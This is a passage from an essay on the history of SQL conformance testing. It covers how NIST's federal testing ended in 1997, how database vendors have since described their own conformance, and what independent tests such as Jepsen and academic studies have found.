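The vendors asked NIST to supply at least one expert to the standards committees and to keep developing and maintaining SQL tests. They did not ask it to continue the whole programme. They did not say who should run the tests and issue certificates, only that vendors, users and government agencies should all have a say. They would apparently have accepted another certifier as long as NIST still wrote the tests.

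The letter shows that Gorman's suspicion was at least too simple. Large vendors benefited from federal tests, which gave them a credential that customers trusted and reduced purchasing disputes. But signing a letter took little commitment, and the four companies offered no money, although NIST's yearly spending on the programme was less than 0.01 per cent of the sales they claimed to represent. Their argument that nobody would fully trust tests owned by vendors partly excuses them, but they could have paid an independent laboratory to take over the work, as manufacturers of electrical goods do.

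The letter is also evidence against a later rumour. In 2002 Joe Celko, a well-known writer on SQL, said in an online discussion that President Clinton had dropped the programme for "a few campaign donations". He gave no evidence, and the companies with the most obvious interest in database rules had been asking for the tests to continue.

According to Gorman, critics met with NIST, the Department of Commerce and members of Congress without success. NIST published its formal notice less than seven weeks after the date of the letter.

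### The search for a new home

NIST's assurances about a successor became weaker as the closing date approached. In September 1996 Skall said that the agency would not "just walk away from conformance tests", and officials promised to keep running them until they found another organisation to take over the programme. In the manual for Version 6.0, Plater and colleagues told agencies to go on requiring validated products after 1 July 1997, when the private sector was to take over, because "validation services will continue to be available". The notice of April 1997 only invited interested parties to establish testing services, and gave them twelve weeks. NIST named no organisation that had agreed to take over.

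Few organisations were obvious candidates to replace NIST. In May 1995, a contributor to an Oracle discussion group knew of no other organisation that tested SQL products, though he had heard that X/Open, a consortium of computer companies, was preparing its own tests. The National Computing Centre in Britain and Computer Logic in Greece had written tests in a project sponsored by the European Community and donated them to Version 6.0. Neither is known to have opened a validation service to replace NIST's.

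X/Open, which by 1998 had become part of The Open Group, came closer. The Open Group licensed a trademark, the Open Brand, to suppliers of conforming products. A supplier had to sign an agreement and "warrant and represent" that each registered product fully conformed, according to The Open Group's *The Open Brand*, so a false claim would have broken a contract. The Open Group's *Relational Database* (1998), issued in January of that year, six months after NIST had closed its service, sets out the technical requirements for databases. As proof of conformance, a supplier had to produce a test report from Release 5 of NIST's own suite.

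The scheme did not truly replace NIST's testing, though it was serious on paper. It covered only SQL used from C and COBOL programs, while NIST had tested five languages. It used the 1995 version of NIST's tests, so it left out the new tests for Intermediate SQL. Above all, it was voluntary, and no federal purchasing rule required the brand.

NIST did arrange a successor of this kind for security products. Government Executive's *NIST takes over security evaluation* (1998) describes a new partnership with the National Security Agency, which had been running its own security evaluations. NIST would accredit private laboratories, check their results and keep a public list of validated products for federal buyers. The same design would probably have suited SQL, which already had tests, procedures and a list.

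A private SQL laboratory would have struggled to stay in business without such support. After July 1997, each agency could specify its own tests or use another method of evaluation, so vendors could not be sure that an agency would accept a new laboratory's certificate. The laboratory would also have had to pay to update the tests, while anyone could download the old ones for free.

Developers kept using the tests. Daniel Gustafsson (2002), who worked on the Mimer database, wrote that his company ran them every day alongside its own and found them useful even for the 1999 standard. Around the same time, somebody asked the developers of PostgreSQL, another database, why they were using tests that were six or seven years old. Tom Lane, one of the project's leading programmers, answered that as far as he knew nothing newer existed. He also regretted that NIST had never written tests above Entry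 level, though Version 6.0 in fact contained many. These accounts fit Gorman's 2001 finding that nobody was testing SQL products for vendors or buyers. Three people close to the trade could have missed a small laboratory, but they are unlikely to have missed one whose certificates mattered to buyers.

### A rule without a test

FIPS 127-2 remained in effect for more than seven years after the testing service ended. NIST's index of September 1997 still included wording for federal contracts requiring that database products "shall conform" to it, although SQL was no longer on the list of standards for which NIST ran tests. An agency head still needed a formal waiver to set the standard aside, but could presumably accept a vendor's promise to conform without telling anyone.

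The index also pointed readers to an online directory of testing programmes, services and tested products. Suppliers filled in the entries themselves. The directory could help a buyer find a laboratory, if one existed, but it was not a list of databases that NIST had checked.

NIST withdrew sixteen other standards in November 1998 but kept its SQL rule, FIPS 127-2, until 8 February 2005, when it withdrew seventeen standards together. NIST's *Announcing Approval of Withdrawal of Seventeen (17) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2005) explains that the seventeen were obsolete or had not kept up with current practice, and that agencies no longer needed federal copies of voluntary standards. FIPS 127-2 still referred to the 1992 SQL standard, which had been revised twice. Four organisations or individuals commented on the proposal, all about codes for place names and government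 bodies. The fact that nobody defended the SQL rule may be weak evidence about the value of testing, because the rule had not led to any testing for years.

No formal system of self-certification replaced NIST's certificates. The government did not require vendors to sign declarations of the kind that ISO/IEC describe, and it kept no public register of such declarations and set no penalty for false ones. The entries on NIST's old list soon expired. A vendor that broke a promise in a contract was still liable under ordinary law, but the buyer had to discover the fault and take action. Outside such contracts, a vendor that did not want the Open Brand could describe its conformance in a manual or brochure however it chose.

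## What vendors claimed after the testing stopped, 1997 to 2026

Two years after NIST closed its testing service, a new edition of the standard, SQL:1999, replaced the three levels of SQL-92 with a long list of numbered features, and vendors began making claims about features on that list. NIST never tested a product against SQL:1999 or any later edition, so these claims rest on the vendors' own checks.

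### Claims by numbered feature

Each feature has a code consisting of a letter and three digits, and a subfeature's code adds a hyphen and another number. For example, E021 covers character data, and E021-08 covers the two functions that convert text to uppercase or lowercase. The standard marks every feature as mandatory or optional. The mandatory features make up Core SQL, and a product must support all of them before its vendor can properly claim conformance. Vendors claim optional features individually.

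A buyer learns more from this than from a level, since a vendor that had most of Intermediate SQL in the 1990s could still claim only Entry. But two conforming products may share little beyond Core SQL, which leaves out much that programmers use. *SQL Taxonomy*, an appendix to a reference book on SQL:1999 that the database company CrateDB republished, lists what a programmer must avoid to stay within Core SQL. The list includes triggers (actions the database performs automatically when data changes), columns that hold true or false, and names longer than 18 characters. A buyer who needs triggers has to look for feature T211 in each vendor's feature list.

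The list has become very long. SQL-92 had about 600 pages, and the 2023 edition, according to Winand, has more than 4,300.

### Why Core SQL grew

Gorman thought Core SQL had become too large and blamed the absence of a big buyer. In *Is SQL a Real Standard Anymore?* he argued that nobody outside the committee shaped the contents of Core SQL, so it grew until only two or three vendors could hope to implement it all and its size became a barrier to the rest.

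Core SQL required more than federal buyers had required. A Hewlett-Packard manual, *Standard SQL and Neoview SQL*, describes Core SQL as all of Entry SQL-92, much of Intermediate and some of Full. NIST had required only Entry SQL, which was the kind of restraint Gorman had in mind.

However, Core SQL mostly stopped growing after that. PostgreSQL's developers, who make a free database, counted 164 mandatory features in the 2003 edition, 179 in 2008 and 177 in both 2016 and 2023. Most of what the committee added to the standard over those twenty years was therefore optional. The lack of a buyer may have enlarged Core SQL, but apparently only once.

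Gorman's estimate of two or three capable vendors also looks too generous. *SQL Conformance*, an appendix to the PostgreSQL manual, notes that no current database claims full conformance to Core SQL:2023. The developers had said the same about Core SQL:2003.

### Gorman's three forecasts

Gorman's 2001 review tested his own predictions, and he had an interest in the result. His company, Whitemarsh, sells database software, workshops and website memberships, and uses its site to promote a paper arguing that standards need enforced conformance tests. But he was also better placed than almost anyone to know what the vendors were doing, and he acknowledged some of the weaknesses in his evidence.

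To test his forecast of fewer vendors, he checked which vendors on the US SQL committee in December 1994 were still members. He found a dramatic fall, though he conceded that he could not attribute it to the end of testing. A worse problem is that the count could only fall, because it left out companies that joined later. It also started sixteen months before the first reports of NIST's change of plan, so some members may have left while the tests were still running. And a vendor could leave the committee and still sell databases. The review supports the narrower conclusion that many established vendors lost interest in writing the standard.

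Without price records, Gorman could not check his forecast of higher costs, and he argued that prices might not have been very informative anyway. He imagined an office with 50 professional staff whose average cost rose from $100,000 to $200,000 a year over twelve years, for a total of about $90 million. A database feature that saved a quarter of their time would be worth $22.5 million. If the price of the database doubled from $50,000 to $100,000 a year, the office would pay at most $600,000 more over the same period.

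The forecast remains untested, and the example rather weakens the case for worrying about it, because a buyer in that office would be right to accept an expensive proprietary feature. But the calculation leaves out the cost of moving to another vendor later, which was Gorman's original concern and could be far larger than any increase in licence fees.

His best evidence was for the third forecast, that vendors would build more features in their own way. In early 2001 he surveyed vendors about their plans for SQL:1999. On each of the first eleven questions, most vendors were implementing something in that area, but the vast majority did not intend to follow the standard. Whitemarsh called a vendor survey it presented in a talk on SQL:1999 "informal", and this one was probably no more rigorous. Still, vendors had little reason to falsely tell the committee's secretary that they planned to ignore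 the standard.

The survey is good evidence that vendors were departing from the standard in 2001, but weaker evidence that they were doing so more than before, because nobody knew how closely their features above Entry level had followed it in 1996. Some vendors had also built those features before the standard covered them. Oracle already had its own language for stored procedures, PL/SQL, when the committee standardised a different one, and switching would have broken its customers' programs. Federal tests might have pushed Oracle to support both.

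### PostgreSQL's count

According to the version 18 manual, PostgreSQL conforms to at least 170 of the 177 mandatory features of SQL:2023. Earlier manuals give comparable figures.

| Edition of the standard | Mandatory features, by PostgreSQL's count | Supported, at least | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL:2003 | 164 | 150 | 91% |
| SQL:2008 | 179 | 160 | 89% |
| SQL:2016 | 177 | 170 | 96% |
| SQL:2023 | 177 | 170 | 96% |

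On these figures, conformance improved over two decades when nobody required it. PostgreSQL is a favourable case because volunteers and many competing companies develop it, and none of them gains much from locking customers in.

The figures are less exact than they look. In *Exact number of mandatory features required for full Core conformance in SQL:2023*, a comment sent to the PostgreSQL project, a reader who had counted 163 mandatory features in one part of the standard and 15 in another asked whether the total should be 178. The manual's list of features PostgreSQL doesn't support has only three entries marked as Core, although the headline figure allows for up to seven. Two concern distinct types, which would let a programmer stop the database from comparing a price with a weight, for example. The third covers stored routines, which PostgreSQL supports in part.

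Some features listed as supported also deviate from the standard. The list of supported features, which Crunchy Data reproduces, includes the function that counts the characters in a text, with a note that PostgreSQL first trims trailing spaces from fixed-length values. If a five-character column holds "ab", the standard answer is 5, but PostgreSQL returns 2. The developers warn that both lists are approximate and that a supported feature may not conform in minor details. They also understate support by listing basic triggers as unsupported, although PostgreSQL has had triggers for decades.

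The developers make these judgements themselves. One of them, Peter Eisentraut, updated the statement for SQL:2023. His note on the change, *pgsql*, records that some functions moved to the "standard" list because the committee had standardized them. PostgreSQL became more conformant in those places without changing. The SQL standard prescribes a table, SQL_FEATURES, in which a database reports its own conformance, with a column for the test that verified each claim. In PostgreSQL this column is always empty, because the project does no formal conformance testing.

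PostgreSQL (2026) announced version 19 on 19 November. The developers had planned to include property graph queries, a new optional part of SQL:2023 that treats data as a network of linked points. According to VictoriaMetrics, a software company that tried the test releases, the developers removed the feature on 7 September, and version 20 is now the earliest that could include it. Nobody had to withdraw a conformance claim, because the feature is optional and the developers had stated in the version 18 manual that PostgreSQL did not implement it.

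### Oracle's table

Oracle has described its conformance in several ways since the tests ended. In the manual for Oracle 10g, a mid-2000s release, Oracle still stated that it had "complied fully" with FIPS 127-2, while noting that the standard was no longer published. For the next release, 11g, Oracle claimed unqualified conformance to SQL:2003. It made no formal claim to the 1992 or 1999 editions because SQL:2003 had superseded them. This was correct procedure, but it meant that Oracle no longer formally claimed the one level at which NIST had tested products.

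Oracle is much more cautious in the manual for release 23. It claims "full or partial conformance" with Core SQL and describes its support feature by feature, using five defined terms. "Full support" means standard syntax and standard meaning. "Equivalent support" means the standard result from nonstandard syntax. "Similar support" means that Oracle provides similar functionality without promising standard syntax or the standard result. Of the 37 main features in the table, Oracle claims 20 without qualification and admits some exception or substitute for the other 17.

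PostgreSQL's 170 out of 177 includes subfeatures, so it can't be fairly compared with Oracle's 20 out of 37. PostgreSQL lists 34 of 36 main features as supported, which is still well ahead of Oracle. Part of the difference is that Oracle records as exceptions the kind of detail that PostgreSQL puts in a comment beside a supported feature.

Many of Oracle's exceptions are tiny. Oracle does not accept the optional word AS before a table's temporary name, or the optional word COLUMN when adding a column. A company of Oracle's size could presumably fix these in weeks, which suggests that large vendors are more likely to fall short of full conformance because too few customers ask for it than because Core SQL is so large. This supports Gorman's point about the missing buyer better than his own argument about size does.

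Other exceptions matter more, such as the way Oracle treats an empty string as null, the marker for a missing value. A search for people whose middle name is known to be blank therefore finds nobody. Oracle openly admits this, and existing programs depend on it.

The table also contains at least one claim that is wrong by Oracle's own definitions. For feature F051, basic dates and times, Oracle claims full support except for the TIME type and a function that returns the local time. It lists no exception for DATE, although Oracle's DATE stores a time of day and the standard's does not. The error seems unlikely to be deliberate, since Oracle discloses a missing AS in the same table. NIST's Entry-level tests would not have caught it, but an independent reviewer of the table probably would have.

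Nobody seems to have reviewed the table closely for some time. In the release 23 manual, it still covers the products of release 12.2, as it did in Oracle's release 18 manual. One entry measures Oracle against SQL:2011, although the introduction to the appendix, in a copy of the release 18 manual, names SQL:2016. Some entries understate what the product can do. For example, Oracle added the standard operator EXCEPT in release 21, but the table still recommends the nonstandard MINUS. A table this out of date would probably not meet the ISO/IEC conditions for a supplier's declaration.

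### Microsoft, IBM, MySQL and SQLite

In the early 2000s, Microsoft and IBM each made a short claim that listed no exceptions. Microsoft stated that SQL Server 2000 complied with the Entry level of SQL-92, an edition that SQL:1999 had already replaced. IBM called its DB2 database "consistent with the SQL 1999 Core standard". Microsoft has since moved closer to Oracle's practice by publishing a separate document that compares SQL Server with the main part of the standard, feature by feature, and notes the differences.

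The developers of MySQL set out an aim: to keep working towards the standard without sacrificing speed or reliability. They give no count of features, but they do describe some differences that could catch a programmer out. Suppose that a row has 1 in column A, and a program runs this statement:

```
UPDATE T SET A = A + 1, B = A
```

Under the standard, B takes the old value of A and becomes 1. In MySQL it takes the new value and becomes 2.

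SQLite, the small database built into most mobile phones, comes with a list of the SQL features it leaves out. The list includes GRANT and REVOKE, the commands that control who may use a table, because SQLite keeps its data in an ordinary file and relies on the operating system for permissions. SQLite also normally accepts text in a column meant for whole numbers, which its developers describe elsewhere as a feature. Neither MySQL nor SQLite ties its general statement to a fixed edition of the standard.

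None of the six vendors and projects supports its current claims with a test by an outside body.

### What would make a claim false

The wording of a claim determines how easily anyone can refute it.

| Claim | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| SQL Server 2000 complies with Entry SQL-92 | One Entry requirement that the product fails |
| DB2 is "consistent with" Core SQL:1999 | One missing Core feature on a strict reading; on a loose one, only a direct conflict |
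| Oracle fully supports a named feature | Any departure from the standard's syntax or meaning in that feature |
| PostgreSQL conforms to at least 170 of 177 features | Eight or more failures, after an allowance for minor details |
| MySQL aims to work towards the standard | Evidence that its developers are not trying |
| A product is "SQL compliant" | One missing Core feature on a strict reading; on a loose one, almost nothing |

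Microsoft's claim was the easiest to check, because the requirements for each level of SQL-92 were fixed and NIST's old tests were free to download. Whether IBM's claim was true depends on what "consistent" meant. If it meant that DB2 had everything in Core SQL:1999, the claim was false, because Core SQL:1999 requires a SET TRANSACTION statement and DB2 had none at the time.

The last phrase in the table appears mainly in sales material. A TechRepublic article of about 2002 called "ANSI/SQL compliant" a "buzzword that is only useful in a sales pitch". Its author could list dozens of Oracle's departures from the standard but found no comparable documentation for SQL Server. More recent promotion can be accurate but give buyers little information. In a blog post on the 2023 edition, Oracle announced that its free developer release already supported "many" of the new features. The post lists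 GREATEST and LPAD among the functions new to the standard, though Oracle had offered both for decades before the committee adopted them.

Users also loosely call databases compliant, which sometimes makes the developers uncomfortable. When somebody wrote on a PostgreSQL mailing list in 2020 that the database was compliant with standard SQL, Laurenz Albe replied on the project's side that they tried to stay close to the standard but that calling PostgreSQL compliant was "an exaggeration". On a strict reading he was right, and the same is true of every other database, since none claims to conform to all of Core SQL:2023.

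## What independent tests of databases have found

No organisation has resumed NIST's testing of SQL products against the standard. In 2018 Guagliardo and Libkin wrote in *How “Standard” is the SQL Standard?* that they knew of no standardised set of test cases and no reference implementation (a model product to compare others with). They either overlooked or discounted NIST's old suite. Academics, consultants and former vendor staff have since made their own measurements, each covering a few products or one part of the language.

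The tests found three kinds of departure from the standard. Some features are missing, and the vendor admits it. Some products accept a feature without an error but do nothing with it. Other features work, but not as the vendor claims or the standard requires. Guagliardo and Libkin consider missing features relatively easy to deal with, because vendors usually document them. A program that needs a missing feature fails at once with an error message, while a program that gets a slightly wrong answer can run for years. A product with an admitted omission does not fully conform to the standard, but it has no conformance gap there, because the vendor's claim is true.

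### Missing features in SQLite

In June 2016 Peter Gulutzan, who had earlier criticised NIST's tests, tested SQLite against the mandatory features of the 2011 SQL standard. He published the results in *SQLite and Standard SQL*, on the blog of his company, Ocelot. For each feature he wrote one short statement, ran it and marked the result "Okay" or "Fail". SQLite passed 75 and failed 59, a pass rate of 56%.

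About half of the failures come from four things that SQLite lacks: privileges, cursors, schemas and stored routines. SQLite leaves access control to the operating system, and this one design decision led to a dozen failures because the standard divides privileges into a dozen entries. The total therefore depends heavily on how the committee happened to divide up the language. Gulutzan was lenient in places. For example, he passed the DATE type even though SQLite accepts invalid dates. He hoped that unfair passes and unfair failures would balance out. Within three days, SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, had questioned one of the failures, and Gulutzan corrected it.

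Winand compares products one feature at a time on his website, Modern SQL. This is more useful than a total to a programmer who wants to know whether a particular statement will work.

A few of SQLite's failures were more serious than a missing feature. At the time of Gulutzan's test, SQLite accepted foreign keys, which require a value in one table to exist in another, but did not enforce them unless the user turned enforcement on.

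### A constraint that did nothing

MySQL had the same kind of fault for much longer. In standard SQL, the author of a table can attach a CHECK constraint, a condition that no row may violate. MySQL used this example when it announced that CHECK would finally work:

```
CREATE TABLE t1 (c1 INTEGER CHECK (c1 > 0));
INSERT INTO t1 VALUES (0);
```

Zero is not greater than zero, so a conforming product rejects the second statement. Before version 8.0.16, released in 2019, MySQL returned "Query OK" for both statements and stored the bad row. The table's definition, when displayed, no longer included the CHECK clause. MySQL presumably accepted the clause so that table definitions written for other databases would load without errors. Newer versions reject the row and report which constraint it violates.

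In April 2004 a user reported the problem with CHECK constraints as critical (Besson (2004), in *Bug #3465 Check constraint*). MySQL's staff confirmed the next day that the product parsed the CHECK clause and ignored it, and they listed column constraints among the features planned for version 5.1. A companion request, Besson (2004), in *Bug #3464 Constraints*, stayed open until January 2019 and had at least five duplicates. In 2016 another user asked MySQL to reclassify it as a bug because the product was breaking the standard. Morgan Tocker, replying for MySQL, insisted that it was a feature request and had to wait until the company had rebuilt its internal catalogue of tables. Someone else noted that triggers could already produce the same effect.

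MySQL's manual states that earlier versions ignored the CHECK clause, which was fair warning to customers who read it carefully. But a customer who moved a working table from another product without seeing this would probably have learned of the problem by finding bad data. NIST's laboratory would have recorded a nonconformity whatever the vendor called it, because CHECK was among the integrity rules that FIPS 127-2 made compulsory in 1993.

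### Serializable in name only

The best-documented differences between databases' claimed and actual behaviour arise when several people use a database at once. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together, such as the two halves of a bank transfer. An isolation level sets how much simultaneous transactions can affect one another. At SERIALIZABLE, the strongest of the four levels in SQL-92, the result must be the same as if the transactions had run one after another in some order.

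Several products have used this name for a weaker guarantee, snapshot isolation, in which each transaction sees the data as it stood when the transaction began. A transaction can save its changes unless another transaction has meanwhile changed the same rows.

Suppose a bank lets a customer overdraw one of two accounts as long as their combined balance does not fall below zero. Each account holds $50, and the customer makes two $90 withdrawals at the same moment.

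| Step | Transaction 1 | Transaction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads both balances: total $100 | |
| 2 | | Reads both balances: total $100 |
| 3 | $10 would remain, so it sets account B to −$40 | |
| 4 | | $10 would remain, so it sets account A to −$40 |
| 5 | Commits | |
| 6 | | Commits |

Each transaction checks the rule and obeys it. They change different rows, so snapshot isolation lets both finish, and the customer ends up owing $80. Under true serializability, whichever transaction came second would read a total of $10 and refuse the withdrawal. This fault is called write skew.

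The bank's rule comes from Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, who traced much of the confusion to the standard itself. One of them, Jim Melton, was the standard's editor. SQL-92 defines its levels mainly by three "phenomena" that a transaction must not experience:

- In a dirty read, a transaction reads a change that another transaction has not yet committed and may still cancel.
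- In a non-repeatable read, a transaction reads the same row twice and gets different values.
- In a phantom, a transaction repeats a search and finds rows that were not there before.

The English definitions are ambiguous. Suppose one transaction is moving $40 between two accounts that each hold $50. It has reduced the first account to $10 but has not yet increased the second when another transaction adds the two balances and gets $60 instead of $100. On a strict reading, this is not a dirty read, because the transfer later succeeds, but the total is still wrong. Berenson and colleagues concluded that the committee must have meant something broader than it wrote.

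Snapshot isolation prevents all three phenomena under a strict reading, but it still allows write skew. A separate clause of SQL-92 requires SERIALIZABLE to provide what is "commonly known as fully serializable execution", but Berenson and colleagues thought people mistook the table of phenomena for the whole definition because it was so prominent. A vendor could have made this mistake in good faith, at least until 1995, but labeling snapshot isolation SERIALIZABLE was still wrong under the standard.

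In *When is "ACID" ACID?*, Bailis (2013) surveyed the isolation levels that 18 databases offered that January. *Highly Available Transactions*, by Bailis, Davidson and colleagues, includes a slightly revised version of the survey.

| Isolation level | Databases with this default | Databases with this as their strongest level |
|---|---|---|
| Serializable | 3 | 10 |
| Snapshot isolation | 1 | 3 |
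| Repeatable read | 3 | 1 |
| Read committed | 8 | 3 |
| Other, or dependent on settings | 3 | 1 |

The SQL standard makes SERIALIZABLE the default, so most of the SQL products in the survey departed from the standard in their default settings. Some of the 18, such as Aerospike, are not SQL databases, so the standard does not apply to them. Bailis worked from documentation and did not run tests. Even a specialist can find the names of isolation levels hard to interpret. The first version of the survey credited nine products with serializability instead of ten, because Bailis had recorded Informix's strongest level as repeatable read, a name that several vendors used for full serializability before the committee gave it a weaker meaning.

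A mislabelled isolation level is a conformance gap, but a weak default that the vendor describes correctly is not. According to Bailis, Oracle 11g's strongest level was called "serializable", but its description matched snapshot isolation. Hermitage, a set of tests by the researcher Martin Kleppmann, showed the same problem in Oracle and also showed that MySQL's "repeatable read" was weaker than its name, as the database blogger Vonng reports. NuoDB's *Transactions*, a page of the product's manual, states that SERIALIZABLE and two other standard levels all use the vendor's own "consistent read". A customer can request serializability and get something else without an error, much as with CHECK in MySQL. PostgreSQL also used the label "serializable" for snapshot isolation until 2011, when its developers added true serializability without any outside body requiring it.

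### Jepsen's tests of vendors' promises

Jepsen, Kyle Kingsbury's testing and consulting business, has analysed more than two dozen databases and related systems since 2013. It compares each product with the vendor's documentation and only incidentally with the SQL standard. Its results therefore measure the conformance gap directly, whereas a survey of manuals cannot detect a product that falls short of its own manual.

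Kingsbury's *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2* (2026) reports four faults in a version of the MariaDB database that keeps copies of the data on several servers. MariaDB had promised "no lost transactions" and an isolation level "between Serializable and Repeatable Read". Kingsbury set up three servers and sent them random transactions that read lists of numbers or added numbers to them. No number occurred twice in the same list, so any later reading of a list showed which additions had survived and in what order. A program called Elle then worked out which transactions must have come before which others. If two transactions each had to come before the other, no one-at-a-time order could explain the results. In some runs Kingsbury also cut network connections and paused or killed the database.

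| Fault | What it took | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confirmed data | All servers crashing at about the same time, on a setting MariaDB recommended | Regularly |
| Loss of confirmed data on a safer setting | Crashes combined with network failures | Once every few hours of testing |
| Lost update: a transaction writes over a change it never saw | Nothing unusual | Not stated |
| Stale read: a new transaction misses a change already confirmed | Nothing unusual | Every few minutes |

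All four were unresolved when Kingsbury published in March 2026. In 2015 he had found that an earlier version could create or destroy money in a simulated bank because its developers had deliberately left out the rule that prevents lost updates. The weakness apparently remained after that report and a change of owner.

VoltDB was one of the three databases in Bailis's survey that defaulted to serializability. In *VoltDB 6.3*, Kingsbury (2016) reported stale reads, dirty reads and lost updates in a later version, which the vendor claimed was strictly serializable. VoltDB fixed them in the next version. In 2025 Jepsen reported a subtler problem in releases 13.15 to 17.4 of Amazon's hosted version of PostgreSQL. At "repeatable read", two transactions could see two unrelated changes happen in opposite orders. Ordinary PostgreSQL prevents this at the same level. The discrepancy is small, but it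 occurred on healthy systems, and a customer would have been unlikely to notice it.

Some products do well. Jepsen's *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, from June 2025, concluded that this financial database, which does not use SQL, appeared to provide the promised strong serializability once its developers had made some fixes. ParticleDB, a new database that its vendor, Orkes, had built with the help of AI, did much worse. In late 2026 Jepsen reported 96 issues in it, including a table whose rows had different columns. Orkes had resolved most of the issues by the end of the work and believed it had since fixed the rest.

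VoltDB and TigerBeetle paid for their own reports, while nobody paid for the one on MariaDB. Vendor-funded testing resembles the Underwriters Laboratories model that Gorman could not find in the database trade in 2001. But no insurer or purchasing rule requires it, so the vendors who pay are probably keener than most to find their faults. Jepsen's cases are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all databases work as their vendors claim. The tests can also be wrong. In October 2026 Jepsen fixed a serious bug in one of Elle's checks, though the MariaDB results rely on a different check. Kingsbury, like NIST, warns that a clean result does not prove correctness.

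### Running one product's tests on another

Most database developers maintain their own large test suites. In *Understanding and Reusing Test Suites Across Database Systems*, Zhong and Rigger (2024) converted the suites for SQLite, PostgreSQL and DuckDB (a database for data analysis) into a common format, then ran each suite on the other two products and on MySQL.

| Source of the tests | Share that the other products passed | Main cause of failures |
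|---|---|---|
| SQLite | Over 98% on each | Same syntax, different result (87.1%) |
| DuckDB | 45.2% on average | Features peculiar to one dialect (70.2%) |
| PostgreSQL | 28.1% on average | Features peculiar to one dialect (72.7%) |

The low figures mostly reflect what the developers chose to test, rather than a breakdown of SQL as a standard. PostgreSQL's suite tests many of PostgreSQL's own features, which no standard requires MySQL to have. Almost all the statements in SQLite's suite are of standard types, and the products nearly always agreed on that suite. This result is more relevant to a buyer who keeps to basic SQL, and it is encouraging, although the test runner skipped some cases that SQLite's developers had marked as unsuitable for MySQL.

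The division operator caused about 104,000 of the failures. DuckDB keeps the fraction when it divides one whole number by another, and SQLite drops it, so 7/2 is 3.5 in DuckDB and 3 in SQLite. Oracle and MySQL also keep the fraction, which Guagliardo and Libkin treat as a departure from the standard. That seems too harsh, because the standard lets the vendor choose the number of decimal places in such a result. Still, a program moved between products that handle division differently could produce wrong figures without warning.

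The exercise also exposed three crashes and three queries that hung or took far too long. One crash, in MySQL, was serious enough to be listed in the public register of security flaws. Developers had missed these faults despite having huge test suites of their own, which suggests that a shared suite would be useful for more than checking conformance. Zhong and Rigger could not include Oracle and SQL Server because the vendors do not publish their tests.

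Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Conformance Testing of Relational DBMS Against SQL Specifications*, came closer to what NIST had done. They translated the standard's rules for 138 keywords and features into the logic programming language Prolog to build a model database. They then generated queries and compared the model's answers with those of MySQL, SQLite, DuckDB and TiDB, a newer MySQL-compatible database. They found 19 bugs, 18 of them new, and 13 inconsistencies. They judged that only 10 of the 32 were departures from the standard and that the other 22 arose from omissions or unclear wording in the standard.

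One of the bugs involves the query `SELECT 3 > (-5 | -4)`. The vertical bar combines two numbers bit by bit. Here `-5 | -4` should give −1, which makes the comparison true. TiDB treated the same bits as an unsigned number, 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, and returned false. MySQL and MariaDB made the same mistake. The standard does not properly specify this operation, so developers had little guidance from it.

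The split between 10 and 22 may be inaccurate. Liu and colleagues cite concatenating a string with a null as an example of an unclear rule, and they report that PostgreSQL treats the null as an empty string. But the standard's detailed rules for strings state that the result is null, and PostgreSQL follows them. If Liu and colleagues missed other passages like this one, the vendors deserve more of the blame and the committee less.

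Some departures from the standard are improvements. Guagliardo and Libkin describe a query that selects the same column twice and then selects everything from the result. The standard treats this as an error because two columns have the same name. PostgreSQL returns both columns, which they consider the most reasonable choice.

### Did ending the tests cause the gap?

Nobody seems to have measured the same products with the same tests before and after 1997. NIST's October 1995 list covered only products submitted voluntarily and tested at Entry level. Later measurements cover other products and other editions of the standard, and several of the testers chose areas where they expected to find problems. Someone could still make a fair comparison by running Version 6.0 of NIST's suite, with its corrections, on current versions of the products that once held certificates. Gulutzan avoided the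 suite in 2016 because newer editions had replaced SQL-92, which made sense for his purpose but left that comparison unmade.

The isolation problem is older than NIST's withdrawal. Two years before the testing service closed, Berenson and colleagues published a critique that described Oracle's "read consistency" as allowing lost updates. Four months later, NIST's list showed no nonconformities in any SQL product. A well-designed two-user test could have caught write skew, but a product could still have passed at a strict setting that few of its customers used. NIST's short, fixed programs would almost certainly have missed the faults in MariaDB's cluster, which took several servers, random transactions and sometimes hours of waiting to find.

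The CHECK constraint is much better evidence that the withdrawal of federal testing was to blame. It belonged to Entry SQL, and a single INSERT statement exposes the fault. If MySQL had applied for a federal certificate in 2000, it would have failed, and a public report would have recorded why. Users who asked for the feature for nearly fifteen years had no comparable leverage. But MySQL probably would not have applied, because testing was voluntary and the product spread largely among people building websites, who had no reason to care about federal purchasing rules. SQLite's developers would probably not have added privileges to a database stored in an ordinary file just to obtain a certificate.

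The growth of the standard explains much of the divergence. NIST took more than four years to produce tests for Intermediate SQL, and if its testing service had survived, it would probably have fallen further behind with each edition. Even allowing for some error, the findings of Liu and colleagues also suggest that many differences begin in the text of the standard. NIST's departure may have done some harm here, because whoever writes a test has to decide what an unclear rule means. But the definitions of the isolation levels were ambiguous throughout NIST's last five years of testing, and the tests did not resolve the ambiguity.

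Market concentration is a weaker explanation. Two vendors already held most of the market in 1996, when the tests were still running, and new products have kept appearing. Liu and colleagues put the number of relational databases at more than 416 in 2023. Popular products do influence others, however. DuckDB partly follows PostgreSQL's behaviour and TiDB follows MySQL's, so a newcomer may deliberately copy a market leader's departures from the standard to win over the leader's customers.

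Customer demand probably matters most. Strict isolation can slow a database down, and customers notice delays more readily than rare errors. *Middleware-based Database Replication* (2007) reports that most production applications used the weaker read-committed level for speed. *Alone Together* (2017) cites a study of a large collection of database applications that found no evidence of programmers changing the default level. MySQL's customers complained about CHECK, but too few left to hurt MySQL, which Zhong and Rigger list as the second most popular database. Demand and testing were connected, however, because the federal rule was itself a form of customer demand.

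The end of testing deprived buyers of a public record of which products met Entry SQL. It probably also let some elementary faults last longer in products that governments wanted to buy. It did not cause the mislabelling of isolation levels, and there is little reason to blame it for faults in clusters or for differences in features that NIST had never tested. Its effect on the features added from 1999 onwards is the most uncertain. Gorman may be right that early tests would have led vendors to build these features in the same way, before customers depended on incompatible versions, but NIST had no tests ready for them, and nobody can test his claim now.

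## How self-certification fared in other fields, 1997 to 2026

The database record covers only one industry, so it is hard to generalise from. Several other schemes have relied on suppliers' own claims, and in some of them outsiders later checked many claims at once. The results range from very poor to fairly good.

### Safe Harbor

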